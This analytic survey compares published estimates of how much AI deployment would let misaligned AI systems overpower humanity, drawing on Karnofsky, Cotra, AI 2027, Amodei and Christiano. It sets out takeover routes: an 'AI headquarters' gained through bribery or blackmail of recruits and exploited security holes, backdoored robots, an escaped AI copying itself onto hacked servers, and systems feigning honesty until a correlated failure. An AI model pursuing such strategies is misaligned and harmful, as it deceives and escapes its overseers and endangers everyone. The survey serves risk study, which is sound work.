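# Published estimates of how much AI deployment would let AI systems overpower humanity

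## What counts as a threshold, and the units the estimates use

People who study AI risk have long argued over whether AI systems could one day overpower humanity, by force or by gaining control of its institutions. Some of them have estimated how much deployment this would take, expressed as a number of running copies of a program, a share of the world's work, or a particular role in armies and factories. The published figures range from a handful of copies to billions. None of them is a calculated minimum, and they differ largely because they refer to different quantities, moments and outcomes.

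An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a company determines through one long and expensive computation. The company can then load the same numbers onto as many computers as it can pay for, and each running instance is a copy. Copies of one model start with the same skills and can work on unrelated tasks at the same time, so authors count them roughly the way they would count workers or soldiers. The worry is about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers and users did not intend.

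### What losing would mean

Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control against human will. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines "defeat" as AIs killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, and he explicitly excludes subtle manipulation. Other writers would also count a quiet capture of governments. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that forecasting takeover directly is confusing, partly because it is unclear what counts as one. She added that a takeover need not kill everybody.

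Disempowerment, humanity's lasting loss of control over its future, is broader than takeover and can happen without one. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe disempowered people as unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. They think this could happen as firms and governments stop needing people, even if no AI plots against them. In the mild version, people stay rich but have no say in where the economy goes. In the severe version, they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

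Extinction is the most demanding outcome for the AIs, because killing every human today would also kill the people who run the power stations they depend on. An estimate for one outcome therefore does not carry over to another. Enough AIs to capture a government might be far too few to keep an electricity grid running by themselves.

### When control goes

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that forecasters should care about the point of no return, the moment after which people can no longer regain control, even if nothing has visibly happened. He was writing for people who work on reducing AI risk, so he defined it as the day they can no longer reduce that risk much. That day could come years before any AI gives orders to anyone. In one of his examples, an advanced system is still confined to its developer's computers, but rivals are about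 to build their own and there is no time to talk them out of it. In another, persuasion software has damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the problem seriously, although AI is not yet very capable at anything else. It is hard to see what number of AI copies would mark that moment. Kokotajlo also allowed that influence might decline over several years, with no single day marking its loss.

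By contrast, everybody would notice an open seizure of power. Self-sufficiency is a different threshold, which Cotra defined in the January 2026 post. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AIs together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots that would let them keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The definition depends on deployment as well as ability, so AIs able to run power plants are not self-sufficient while people still run the plants.

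The scenario AI 2027, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, shows how far apart these moments can lie. In the story, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of keeping control, though it is a time of great optimism and soaring GDP. Robot production reaches a million a month by the end of 2028, and the killing starts in mid-2030. If the threshold is the loss of control in December 2027, the story puts the AI required at several hundred thousand copies inside one company, with no robot army. If the threshold is the killing in 2030, the story supports a much larger estimate, a robot economy that has spread over large parts of the ocean.

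Cotra finds it plausible that AIs could take over and stay in control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Self-sufficiency would then come after the seizure of power, not before it as in AI 2027.

### What kind of claim a number is

Few authors state a threshold outright. Cotra comes closest, in a later post on Planned Obsolescence about what she calls AI production supremacy, the stage at which the whole industry that makes and powers AI would produce more if the humans left. By then, she writes, every country relies on a fully automated military and a takeover would be "trivial". She treats this stage as sufficient for a takeover and places it well past bare self-sufficiency. She treats self-sufficiency as necessary for AIs to kill everyone without also destroying themselves. Neither claim gives the smallest AI population that could win.

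Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies is illustrative, meaning that he uses it in an argument without claiming that a smaller number would be too few. He estimated that the first developer of human-level AI could run that many copies, and judged that to be plenty. In the same essay he argues that a single AI that escaped onto other people's servers could also be dangerous, so he cannot have meant the large number as a minimum.

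The copy counts in AI 2027 are the size the company's AI workforce happens to have reached when control is lost. They come from a forecast of how many chips the company would own and what share it would use to run AIs. Nobody tested whether half as many copies would have been enough. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they are "not particularly attached" to this scenario and that they explored many other branches while writing it, and it would be a mistake to quote their numbers as what a takeover requires. Estimating a real minimum would require a model of the contest itself, including what each extra AI adds and how the defenders respond, and none of these writers offers one.

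### What the authors count

The simplest measure is the number of copies, but it ignores speed, which varies widely. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, expects that a developer could reuse its training hardware to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Multiplying copies by speed gives human-speed equivalents, so a million such copies would count as 10 to 100 million people thinking at normal speed.

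Multiplying the number of copies by their speed leaves out the kind of work and the hours worked. One copy at fifty times human speed can do a person's year of work in a week if the work is pure thought. Amodei notes that the response time of the physical world may hold it back. For example, a fast copy has no advantage over a slow one while waiting for concrete to set. A copy can also run around the clock, three times as long as a person's eight-hour day. Estimates in "workers" usually include that factor of three, while estimates in "people" often leave it out.

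A company also has to choose between running many copies and running fast ones. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, considers a hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters running on 1,000 of the specialised chips that Dean expects a leading company to have in 2027. Configured for many copies, the chips run about 440,000, each producing 45 tokens a second. (A token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of a word.) Configured for speed, they run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. If ten tokens a second counts as human speed, the first configuration is worth about two million human-speed equivalents, about fifteen times as many as the 135,000 from the second configuration on the same hardware.

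Other authors measure shares. Kulveit and colleagues look at the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work, which has stayed near 60 percent in the United States for over a century. If it fell towards zero, people would have lost much of their hold on the economy whatever the number of AIs. Cotra prefers to ask what would happen if one side walked out:

- **Adequacy:** without any humans, the machines in a sector could still produce something, however little.
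- **Parity:** removing the AIs would hurt output more than removing the humans.
- **Supremacy:** removing the humans would raise output.

These tests avoid a problem with phrases like "AI does half the work". People and machines multiply each other's output, so their contributions need not add up to 100 percent. In Cotra's farming example, yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent without machines, and would fall by 100 percent without people.

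Other estimates measure physical and military capacity, meaning how much of the economy and the armed forces AI systems operate. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an influential early account of how humans might lose control, is of this type and contains no head count. Estimates concerned with self-sufficiency count both robots and people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debate how many people an AI civilisation would still need for physical jobs. Cotra thinks it could be thousands, alongside millions of robots, while Lee thinks tens of millions of people is closer to the right number.

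### From computer chips to copies

Most copy counts start from hardware. The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations done per second. Training is the computation that creates a model, and inference is the computation that runs it afterwards. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on how many human-level AIs the world might start with, puts the method in one line: divide the computing power available by the computing power one AI needs. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do virtually anything a human professional can.)

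*Counting AGIs* also reproduces a sum by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, for OpenAI's model GPT-4. The steps are these:

1. Training GPT-4 took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, spread over 115 days, or about 10 million seconds. The hardware was therefore doing about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.
2. Producing one token takes about 2 FLOP for each parameter. Davidson put GPT-4 at about 5 × 10^11 parameters, which makes 10^12 FLOP per token.
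3. The training hardware could therefore produce about 3 million tokens a second.
4. At ten tokens a second for each copy, which Davidson treats as human speed, that is 300,000 copies.

The number is so large because training a model means processing a huge amount of text. Davidson's calculation uses a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 10 trillion tokens for a model of this size. A single copy working at ten tokens a second would need more than 30,000 years to process that many. The developer does it in four months, using about three times as much compute per token, and can then use all that hardware to run copies.

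The ratio also grows as models are scaled up. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the training data takes a hundred times as much computation to train but only ten times as much to run, so the training hardware can run ten times as many copies. On that assumption, Davidson projected 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. GPT-5 was not scaled up this way. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power and AI progress, estimates that GPT-5 uses between 100 and 600 billion FLOP per token, which is less than Davidson assumed for GPT-4.

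Davidson is also generous in assuming that chips run models as efficiently as they train them. Chips are usually less efficient at running models because they tend to wait for data from memory. Epoch AI assumes that the chips serving OpenAI's users deliver only 5 to 30 percent of their rated speed.

To compare hardware of different makes and ages, analysts convert it to H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 chip, which does about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses the chip's rating for 8-bit numbers, which is almost exactly twice as high, so estimates can differ by a factor of two because of this choice alone. Davidson calculates that GPT-4's training hardware did the work of 3,000 H100s running at full capacity. At the efficiency Epoch AI assumes for inference, running 300,000 copies would take roughly 10,000 to 60,000 H100-equivalents.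 Even the higher number is small compared with the 1.74 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025, or with the world total, which had passed 15 million by the time Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

The least reliable step is converting computing power into a number of people. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks AIs could already do, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. It compared the tokens OpenAI's models produce with the tokens a person might get through in a working day. The more traditional approach divides the computing power of the same hardware by a guess at that of a human brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, and gives about 100,000 digital workers. The two results differ about seventyfold.

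### Hostility as a premise

Nearly all the head counts assume that the AIs are hostile. Karnofsky openly asks the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity, and then asks only whether the AIs would succeed. He leaves the question of why they might want to for other essays. His figure therefore doesn't measure how likely a takeover is, and someone who thinks hostile AI is very improbable could consistently accept it. AI 2027 is a partial exception, since its scenario describes how training produces a misaligned model. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't depend on the AIs being hostile or having a plan.

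Karnofsky's argument assumes that AIs are coordinated as well as hostile, and it depends heavily on the coordination. He considers the objection that many companies and governments would each have their own AIs, which would keep one another in check, and replies that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. That follows if the AIs side with each other. This is called correlated defection, in which many AI systems turn against the people they work for at about the same time. Without it, the relevant number is how many AIs would defect together, which could be a small fraction of those running.

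## Karnofsky: a population of AIs comparable to humanity

Karnofsky published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on Cold Takes in 2022, for readers who found the idea of AI at war with humanity comical. Earlier writers had mostly imagined a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, described a system that could hack into software across the world, manipulate people and design weapons able to overpower any army. Karnofsky suspects that many readers already find this convincing, but he argues that AIs no cleverer than people could also defeat humanity.

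The AI in Karnofsky's example has no body but can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. He assumes there are a very large number of copies of it, working together against people. He compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. In his view, anyone who would worry about those humans should worry about the AIs.

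### The sum in the footnotes

Karnofsky estimates the number of copies by assuming that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP/s. A developer that used as much computation to run the model as to train it would get 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies running for a year each.

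How many copies could run at once depends on how long the training took, which Karnofsky leaves open. Hardware that finished the training in a year could run about 300 million copies. Hardware that finished it in 115 days, as in Davidson's calculation for GPT-4, would be about three times as powerful, so it could run about a billion.

Karnofsky writes that several hundred million copies would be equal to over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion. Because copies can run round the clock, 300 million of them would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion full-time employees, at about 2,000 hours a year each.

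Karnofsky treats this population as a starting point. Copies that do skilled work earn money, and their owner can spend it on more hardware. The copies can also look for ways to run more copies on the same hardware, and the extra copies can join the search. He thinks this could quickly bring the population to billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one, but he gives no growth rate.

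*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the amount of thinking done by AI systems grows about 25-fold a year on current trends. This combines tenfold annual growth in effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, with 2.5-fold growth in the computing power for running models. At that rate, 300 million copies would become 7.5 billion within a year, nearly one for every living person. But most of that growth comes from training, where a better model counts as more workers. Counting only the growth in computing power for running models, reaching 8 billion copies would take about three and a half years.

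### Where the inputs come from

Karnofsky took his inputs from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), a report by a colleague at Open Philanthropy. Cotra tried to estimate when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Karnofsky's summary in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she asked what it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest things humans do.

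Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so Cotra used six reference points. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists them, including all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved, and the computation one human brain performs between birth and the age of 32. Three others start from the processing power of the brain and use experience with neural networks to estimate how much training a model of that size needs. They differ in the effective horizon, which is how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. That is a few minutes' worth at most in Cotra's example of customer service calls, but it might be years' worth for abilities that evolution shaped over generations.

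For these three, she calculates the training cost as a product:

training FLOP = (FLOP per second of thinking) × (seconds per horizon) × (number of horizons)

The FLOP per second of thinking is also the compute needed to run one copy, so it cancels out when Karnofsky divides training compute by running compute, leaving the number of seconds of experience the model gets in training. In Cotra's model, then, the 300 million years are the amount of experience the AI gets in training. A person reaches 32 with 32 years of experience, so Karnofsky is in effect assuming an AI that learns about ten million times less efficiently than a person. This inefficiency is why the population is so large. If someone found a way to train a human-level model on much less experience, the developer would need much less hardware and would start with far fewer copies.

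Karnofsky chose 10^30 FLOP for a world in which this AI arrives around 2036, well before Cotra's central forecast. He notes that this is about ten times the computation she expected to be available by then, and about the 30th percentile of what she thought necessary with a short horizon. In *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a critic calculated that a training run of this size would cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's yearly output. Prices should fall a good deal by 2036, but the critic still thought a government would probably fund and direct the project.

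The compute needed to run a model is harder to match with the report. Karnofsky describes 10^14 FLOP/s as about a tenth of the central estimate. That fits Cotra's central estimate for the human brain, 10^15, but she centred her distribution for a transformative model on 10^16 to allow for the crude designs of 2020. A model built in 2036 could well need less compute than that, but using 10^16 instead of 10^14 changes the result a hundredfold, as the second row of this table shows.

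| Training cost (FLOP) | Running cost (FLOP/s) | Copy-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 (Karnofsky) | 10^14 (Karnofsky) | about 300 million |
| 10^30 (Karnofsky) | 10^16 (Cotra's centre) | about 3 million |
| 10^31 (Cotra's median, short horizon) | 10^16 (Cotra's centre) | about 30 million |
| 10^38 (Cotra's median, long horizon) | 10^16 (Cotra's centre) | about 300 trillion |

Karnofsky says that his assumptions make the number smaller, and that a later arrival date or Cotra's central assumptions would raise it. For most of Cotra's range the population is far larger than his, but at the short-horizon end it is about ten times smaller. He makes other simplifications only to have something concrete to picture. For example, he notes that Cotra did not literally predict a single system from a single training run. A developer might also run fewer copies of a larger model or more copies of a smaller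 one, and he assumes that it would get at least as much work out of them.

Since 2022, forecasters have mostly moved their predicted dates for human-level AI closer, and by Karnofsky's reasoning an earlier date means fewer copies. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) revisits Cotra's report. It cites an analysis by John Crox, based on Epoch AI's data, which found that Cotra had expected better algorithms to make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, while the real gain was about 200 percent. Her forecast, centred on the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. If human-level AI takes less computation than she thought, its developer will own less hardware when it arrives. The same progress would then increase the number of copies faster.

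Alexander thinks Cotra's estimates of how much computation AGI needs have held up. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating this was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. If so, the 10^30 in Karnofsky's calculation is little more than a placeholder. Using the size of companies' 2026 training runs instead gives a far smaller population.

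### Objections to the ratio

Karnofsky also posted the essay on two discussion forums, where several readers questioned the ratio between training and running costs. One asked what would happen if the developer had spent 99 percent of its budget on training, leaving almost nothing for running copies. The answer depends largely on whether the developer owns its hardware or rents it by the hour. Karnofsky conceded that the first such model might use up everything its developer had, but he expected that backers who had put up that much for a speculative project would find at least as much again once it worked. Computing also keeps getting cheaper, so before long somebody would have twice the resources that training takes, which is enough for his argument.

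Another reader checked the ratio a different way. In training, a language model reads most of its text once, and reading a token takes roughly as much computation as writing one. A developer that spends equal sums on training and running a model can therefore generate about as much text as the model read, within a factor of ten. The reader accepted that this was a very large amount of work, but pointed out that the supply of training text is limited. Perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much was available as OpenAI had used for GPT-3, its 2020 model. On this view, the AI population grows for a few years and then levels off, while the copies keep improving.

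By Davidson's figures, one copy of GPT-4 would need more than 30,000 years to get through its training text, while Karnofsky's model needs 300 million years of experience. The rest would have to come from sources other than fresh text, such as repeated reading, artificial data or practice in simulated tasks. The reader gave repetition and artificial data a 30 percent chance of making a big difference, and thought the odds would improve if developers returned to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from the results.

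Developers did return to it, but they also changed how they run models in a way that reduces the number of copies. Since OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, they have got better answers by letting a model compute for longer on each question. Ord (2025) calculates in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if each copy of a newly trained model uses 100 times as much computation, the hardware that trained it can run only a hundredth as many copies, or the same number at a hundredth of the speed.

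Ord's argument also applies to the step from hundreds of millions of copies to billions. That step requires copies to earn more than they cost, and he thinks the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they would replace. If so, policymakers and safety researchers might be able to examine such a system before it had much effect on the economy.

One forum estimate supposes that the first AIs to match top human experts cost ten times as much as those experts, and that their developer has $15 million worth of computing power an hour. That would be enough to run about 20,000 human equivalents, against Karnofsky's several hundred million. The person who made the estimate thought the shortage might last three months or less, because costs fall so fast, and that by the time such copies were plentiful the developer might have AIs substantially better than human experts to run. I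 think this is a strong objection to Karnofsky's starting figure but a weak one to his conclusion, since a delay of a few months wouldn't save anyone.

### "In the same ballpark"

The calculation doesn't estimate how many AIs it would take to overpower humanity. Karnofsky writes that if something has human-like skills, wants to disempower humanity and has a population "in the same ballpark" as humanity's or larger, then "we've got a civilization-level problem". He calls this most of what people need to know, but gives no calculation to support it.

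Karnofsky's starting figure of 300 million doesn't clearly pass the test, because it is about 4 percent of the 7.9 billion people he counts. To get into the ballpark, he needs the AI population to grow into the billions, and he gives no numbers for that growth. His calculation shows that a very large population is possible, but it is his judgement that such a population would be enough.

Karnofsky's test could be set too high or too low. When a reader suggested that human history had already shown what happens when civilisations collide, Karnofsky agreed that the comparison was close and said that such collisions often end in disaster for the losing side. Another reader mentioned the conquistadors, who were hugely outnumbered in the Americas. Their victories suggest that a much smaller population can win if it has better weapons and local allies. But if two sides are equal in number and skill,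 and one starts with no bodies, land or weapons, it is hard to see why that side should be the favourite.

The copies would also be hard to put to use. In *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, the critic imagines a manager at a trading firm who suddenly has a million new staff and must write their job descriptions and decide who reports to whom. New medicines and machines also need physical prototypes, trials and regulatory approval, which hundreds of millions of desk workers couldn't speed up much. The critic concedes that scientific research may divide easily into separate tasks, and that more capable AIs could supervise the others. The critic still finds an AI takeover plausible, and thinks Karnofsky's conclusion doesn't require so many copies.

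### The headquarters

In an appendix, Karnofsky describes how AIs without land or weapons might get them. He calls the account speculative and offers it as a set of examples. He expects companies to deploy AIs very widely because it is profitable, with AIs advising on top-level company decisions and perhaps operating cars, robots and military drones. He thinks hostile AIs would mostly behave well during this period, just as people planning a revolution avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. A few might get caught stealing or lying, but he doesn't expect that to make the world give up on AI.

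Their weak point is that most of the servers sit in a few places. Once the threat became obvious, people could attack those places or switch them off. The AIs therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property under their control where they can run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment. He suggests several ways to get one:

- They could recruit people with money, blackmail or promises of good treatment later. The recruits would buy the land and rent the servers, so on paper the site would belong to humans.
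- They could exploit security holes at the company that runs them. Managers would see AIs hard at work on profitable projects while the AIs used the servers for their own purposes.
- They could defend a piece of territory with drones they already operated, or make a deal with a government.

The critic also suggests that governments racing to build human-level AI might do the work in hardened sites with their own power supply, out of reach of missiles, and that such a site would give AIs a ready-made headquarters.

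After that, the AIs would not have to beat everyone at once. A headquarters with enough destructive power could deter an attack, much as some small countries do today, and the AIs could spread out over several sites or go underground. Meanwhile, they could sell robots with hidden back doors and work on weapons, including biological ones. When they finally attacked, AIs elsewhere would join in. People could shut those AIs down but would then lose the use of them, while the headquarters would keep all of its AIs. This last step relies heavily on AIs from different companies taking the same side, which many of the forum comments dispute. Karnofsky replied that the question of why AIs would do this was one for another essay.

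Karnofsky doesn't specify how large a headquarters the AIs would need, saying only that a "relatively modest" amount of property could house a huge population. A forum reader thought the AIs would need much more to survive without people. They would have to run a city-sized economy, with many thousands of human-shaped robots to drive trucks, staff power plants and build more robots, and the reader thought a million robots would probably be enough. Another reader answered that the AIs could use existing chips and scrap for decades while they rebuilt the rest. Karnofsky's definition of defeat includes forcibly containing people as well as killing them, so the AIs might not have to survive without people.

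### A world with few AIs

Karnofsky also asks what would happen if people allowed human-level AI only a tiny share of the world's computing power. He thinks this could be more dangerous, because there would be a lot of hardware that could run AIs and very few AIs competing for it. The researcher Carl Shulman describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

A single AI could start this process by hacking into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, finding a few human helpers and earning money to pay for more servers and more copies. To outsiders, this might look like a group of people renting computers to trade on the financial markets. In this world, Karnofsky would worry about any AI able to find enough security holes, and he thinks the state of computer security makes that a serious concern.

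This part of the essay is the hardest to reconcile with a threshold. The number of AIs people have deployed hardly matters here, because the escaped AI makes the other copies itself. The ballpark test still applies to the resulting population, whose size depends on how many chips the AI can get. By Karnofsky's estimate of the computation needed to run a copy, a single H100 has the raw speed for ten copies, while by Cotra's, one copy needs ten H100s. On Cotra's estimate, the population would grow much more slowly if the AI had to steal or rent its computing power. Ord similarly argues that human thieves save relatively little by stealing a model if most of the cost lies in running it.

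### Amodei's country of geniuses

In January 2026 Amodei made a similar argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, but with fewer and much more capable AIs. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work by itself for days or weeks. He thought it might be one or two years away, though possibly much further. A developer could run millions of fast copies, which together he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

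Amodei asks the reader to imagine advising a major state on national security when a country of 50 million people appears around 2027. Each of its people is much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, and the country takes ten mental steps for every one that other countries take. He thinks it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world", by military means or through influence, if it chose to.

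Amodei doesn't derive the 50 million figure, which is illustrative. It fits his technical description, which comes to tens or hundreds of millions of human-speed equivalents. But he also gives the country a tenfold speed advantage, so it is unclear whether he means 50 million human-speed equivalents or 500 million. Taken at face value, 50 million is about 1 percent of the world's working-age population, well below Karnofsky's rough estimate. Amodei relies on the AIs' greater ability to make up the difference. He mentions that people once had the same fear about Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, which both had more than 50 million people and did not take over the world.

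Ord used an earlier version of Amodei's estimate, also in the millions, to illustrate how inference scaling shrinks a population. If the first powerful AIs need 100 times as much computation per copy, a few million copies become a few tens of thousands, or the copies lose their speed advantage and may even think more slowly than people.

Amodei regards the lack of bodies as the best counterargument to his claim. He answers that the AIs could take over existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and speed up the development of robots. He adds that people already exercise a good deal of power at a distance, through others who have never met them. He is much less certain that the country would choose to attack. He rejects both the view that training inevitably produces AIs that seek power and the view that it can't, and he points to deception, blackmail and scheming that developers have already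 seen in their models.

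## Christiano: AI systems running most of the economy and the military

In *What failure looks like* (March 2019), Paul Christiano, a researcher who ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, described a future in which people have already put AIs in charge of factories and armies because the AIs did the work better. Karnofsky's AIs, by contrast, start without land or weapons and have to find some. Christiano expected AI systems to work in companies, police forces, bureaucracies and armies for some time before anything obviously went wrong. He wrote the piece to correct the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which a malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains the upper hand over everyone else. If progress were very fast, he thought, much the same problems would play out inside one AI laboratory.

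In Part I of the essay, Christiano argues that machine learning works best on goals that people can score quickly, because it improves by trial and error. To get Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would be good for society is harder, because nobody can score that in time to learn from it. Christiano expects AI to widen this gap. Police forces would get much better at lowering the number of reported crimes, partly by hiding failures and suppressing complaints, and companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. People could correct the measures for a while, but eventually this would become too complicated for human reasoning, and they would lose the ability to steer society even though no AI had set out to take it from them.

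Christiano doubts there would be any moment when everyone agreed that this had happened. He calls this scenario "going out with a whimper", and it has no threshold. The scenario in Part II, "going out with a bang", has one because the AIs in it seek power for themselves.

### From training to collapse

Training an AI system means trying out a vast number of possible behaviors and keeping those that score well. Christiano argues that once the systems understand the world well enough, training may produce some that seek influence, meaning they try to expand their own power. Such a system would score well, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Its developers would see the same results as from a system that simply did what they wanted.

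He said he didn't know how often this would happen. Many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence, while the goal its developers intend is a much narrower target, so influence-seekers might be common. But developers change a model little by little, and it may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to gain by pretending. He found it very plausible that developers would get influence-seeking systems by default, and possible, though less likely, that they would get them almost every time even if they tried hard not to.

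Influence-seeking systems would be hard to weed out. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, the best strategy for an influence-seeking system is to seem honest. Christiano calls the defences against such systems "immune systems", and they work only while the defenders understand more than the influence-seekers do. Once AIs can outthink people, people will need other AIs to detect influence-seekers, and training could make some of those AIs influence-seekers too.

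For a long time, the influence-seekers would be useful, earning money for their owners and giving policy advice reasonable enough that people kept asking for it. Occasionally one would fail badly. For example, an automated company might run off with the money, or a law enforcement system might seize resources and resist attempts to shut it down. People would keep handing over work during this time. They would know there was some danger, but they would find it hard to say how much, and a remedy might be expensive.

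At some point, Christiano writes, "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure". In such a failure, many automated systems go wrong at about the same time for connected reasons, leaving too few working systems to replace them. Before that point, a system that wants influence does best by behaving well, because people would survive the failure and replace the system. After it, the system may do better by helping to cause the failure and holding power afterwards, even if its goals have not changed.

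Christiano expects the collapse to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible. In his scenario, a few systems go wrong in response to a local problem. Their failures worsen the problem and push other systems further from their training conditions, so those systems start failing too, and frightened people then make mistakes as well.

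Some of the systems in this cascade are malfunctioning, and others are using the opportunity to gain influence. Christiano does not separate the two, but they affect recovery differently. A society can usually repair its machines after an accident, however bad. In his account, this collapse is permanent because it leaves behind influence-seeking systems too sophisticated for people to get rid of.

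He also describes a version without any visible destruction. As armies and bureaucracies become more automated, leaders depend on a complicated system. One day a general gives an order and nothing happens. The leaders panic and order a strong response, but that order has to go through the same system.

### A degree of dependence

Christiano's argument depends on what would stop working if the AIs failed, and whether people could get it going again while some of the AIs tried to prevent them, not on how many AIs there are. A few dozen AIs running a country's electricity grid and air defences could leave it helpless if they all failed on the same night, while a million copies writing advertisements could fail without much harm. Karnofsky needs a large population because his AIs have to build up their power from nothing, whereas Christiano's already run most of the economy and the military.

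People could pass the threshold, or Kokotajlo's point of no return, without noticing. The systems that would cause a failure behave well beforehand, so a good record shouldn't reassure anyone. Christiano adds that if people become good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one, the kind most likely to change their minds. Nobody can fully test whether a society would recover from such a failure without having one.

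People may also have good reasons for each step towards dependence. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, asks why people wouldn't take control back once they saw things going wrong. Clarke is writing about part I, but much of the answer applies to part II. If researchers found that using electricity would eventually make the future worse than it could have been, people would probably look for ways to modify the grid, and some would try to discredit the research. Clarke thinks they would be unlikely to give up electricity, because doing so would at the very least destabilise society. Skills would disappear too. If most doctors and lawyers were AIs, there would be little reason to pay for many medical and law schools, and after a generation few people could take the work back.

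Clarke finds a precedent in the colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and metal tools. Refusing was dangerous, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. So each tribe was better off trading, but together they gave the settlers the land from which to dominate the country. A government deciding whether to automate its army while its rivals automate theirs would be in a similar position.

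### What he later said about scale

In December 2021, Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, asked Christiano why a misaligned AI would be so much worse than a bad employee. Christiano thought the comparison was quite good, except that there would be ten bad employees for every living person. A little later he spoke of 10 billion humans and 100 billion human-level AIs, "or something like that". The AI figure, more than 300 times Karnofsky's starting population, is illustrative, and Christiano didn't derive it. He was describing a world in which machines do almost all the important mental work, and he didn't imply that a tenth as many AIs would be safe.

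Christiano explained why such a world would be hard to reverse. If AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, there is nobody else to hand the work to. By the time people realised things were going badly, the AIs could stop them from changing course. He thought that, by default, AI systems would be running "most militaries that mattered", so the badly behaving AIs would include whichever ones receive the order to bomb a city. He didn't say how much of an army would have to be automated for this, or whether people would still formally command it.

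He also guessed that it would take about three years, and most likely between one and five, to go from AI that doubles what people can get done to AI that makes human labour obsolete. He reasoned that the cost of running a given AI system tends to halve in roughly a year. Halving the cost has little effect while AI does little of the world's work, but once AIs can replace workers, it is more like doubling the workforce. On this estimate, a government that waited for clear signs of dependence might have only a few years to act on them.

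Earlier in 2021 Christiano had published a story with more detail. AI systems start by running factories, warehouses, shipping and construction, and defence contractors use them to design drones. Before long, people can judge the results only by whether profits rise and cities stay safe in war games. For some time people could still shut everything down, but any country that did so alone would lose its military relevance, so none does. By the end, people have to ask another AI whether a factory is making weapons or household goods. Then machines tamper with the sensors, seize the data centres and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

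Unlike the AIs in part II, these don't have hidden goals of their own. They have learned to make everything look good by the measures people gave them, and in the end the surest way to do that is to control the measurements. In Christiano's story, alignment proves harder than he expects, society copes better and the outcome is still worse. He put it at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He doesn't say what share of the economy the AIs run or how many AIs there are. His only figures that bear on scale are a possible war involving "billions of drones" and a guess that it would take 3 to 30 years to get from a slightly strange world to runaway technological change.

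The fullest list of what AIs would be doing comes from Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023). In the world he imagines there, AI systems

- design and run warehouses, factories and data centres;
- design and operate robots;
- write the large majority of all code;
- handle complicated lawsuits;
- make most trades and run most investment firms;
- would do the fighting if there were a war.

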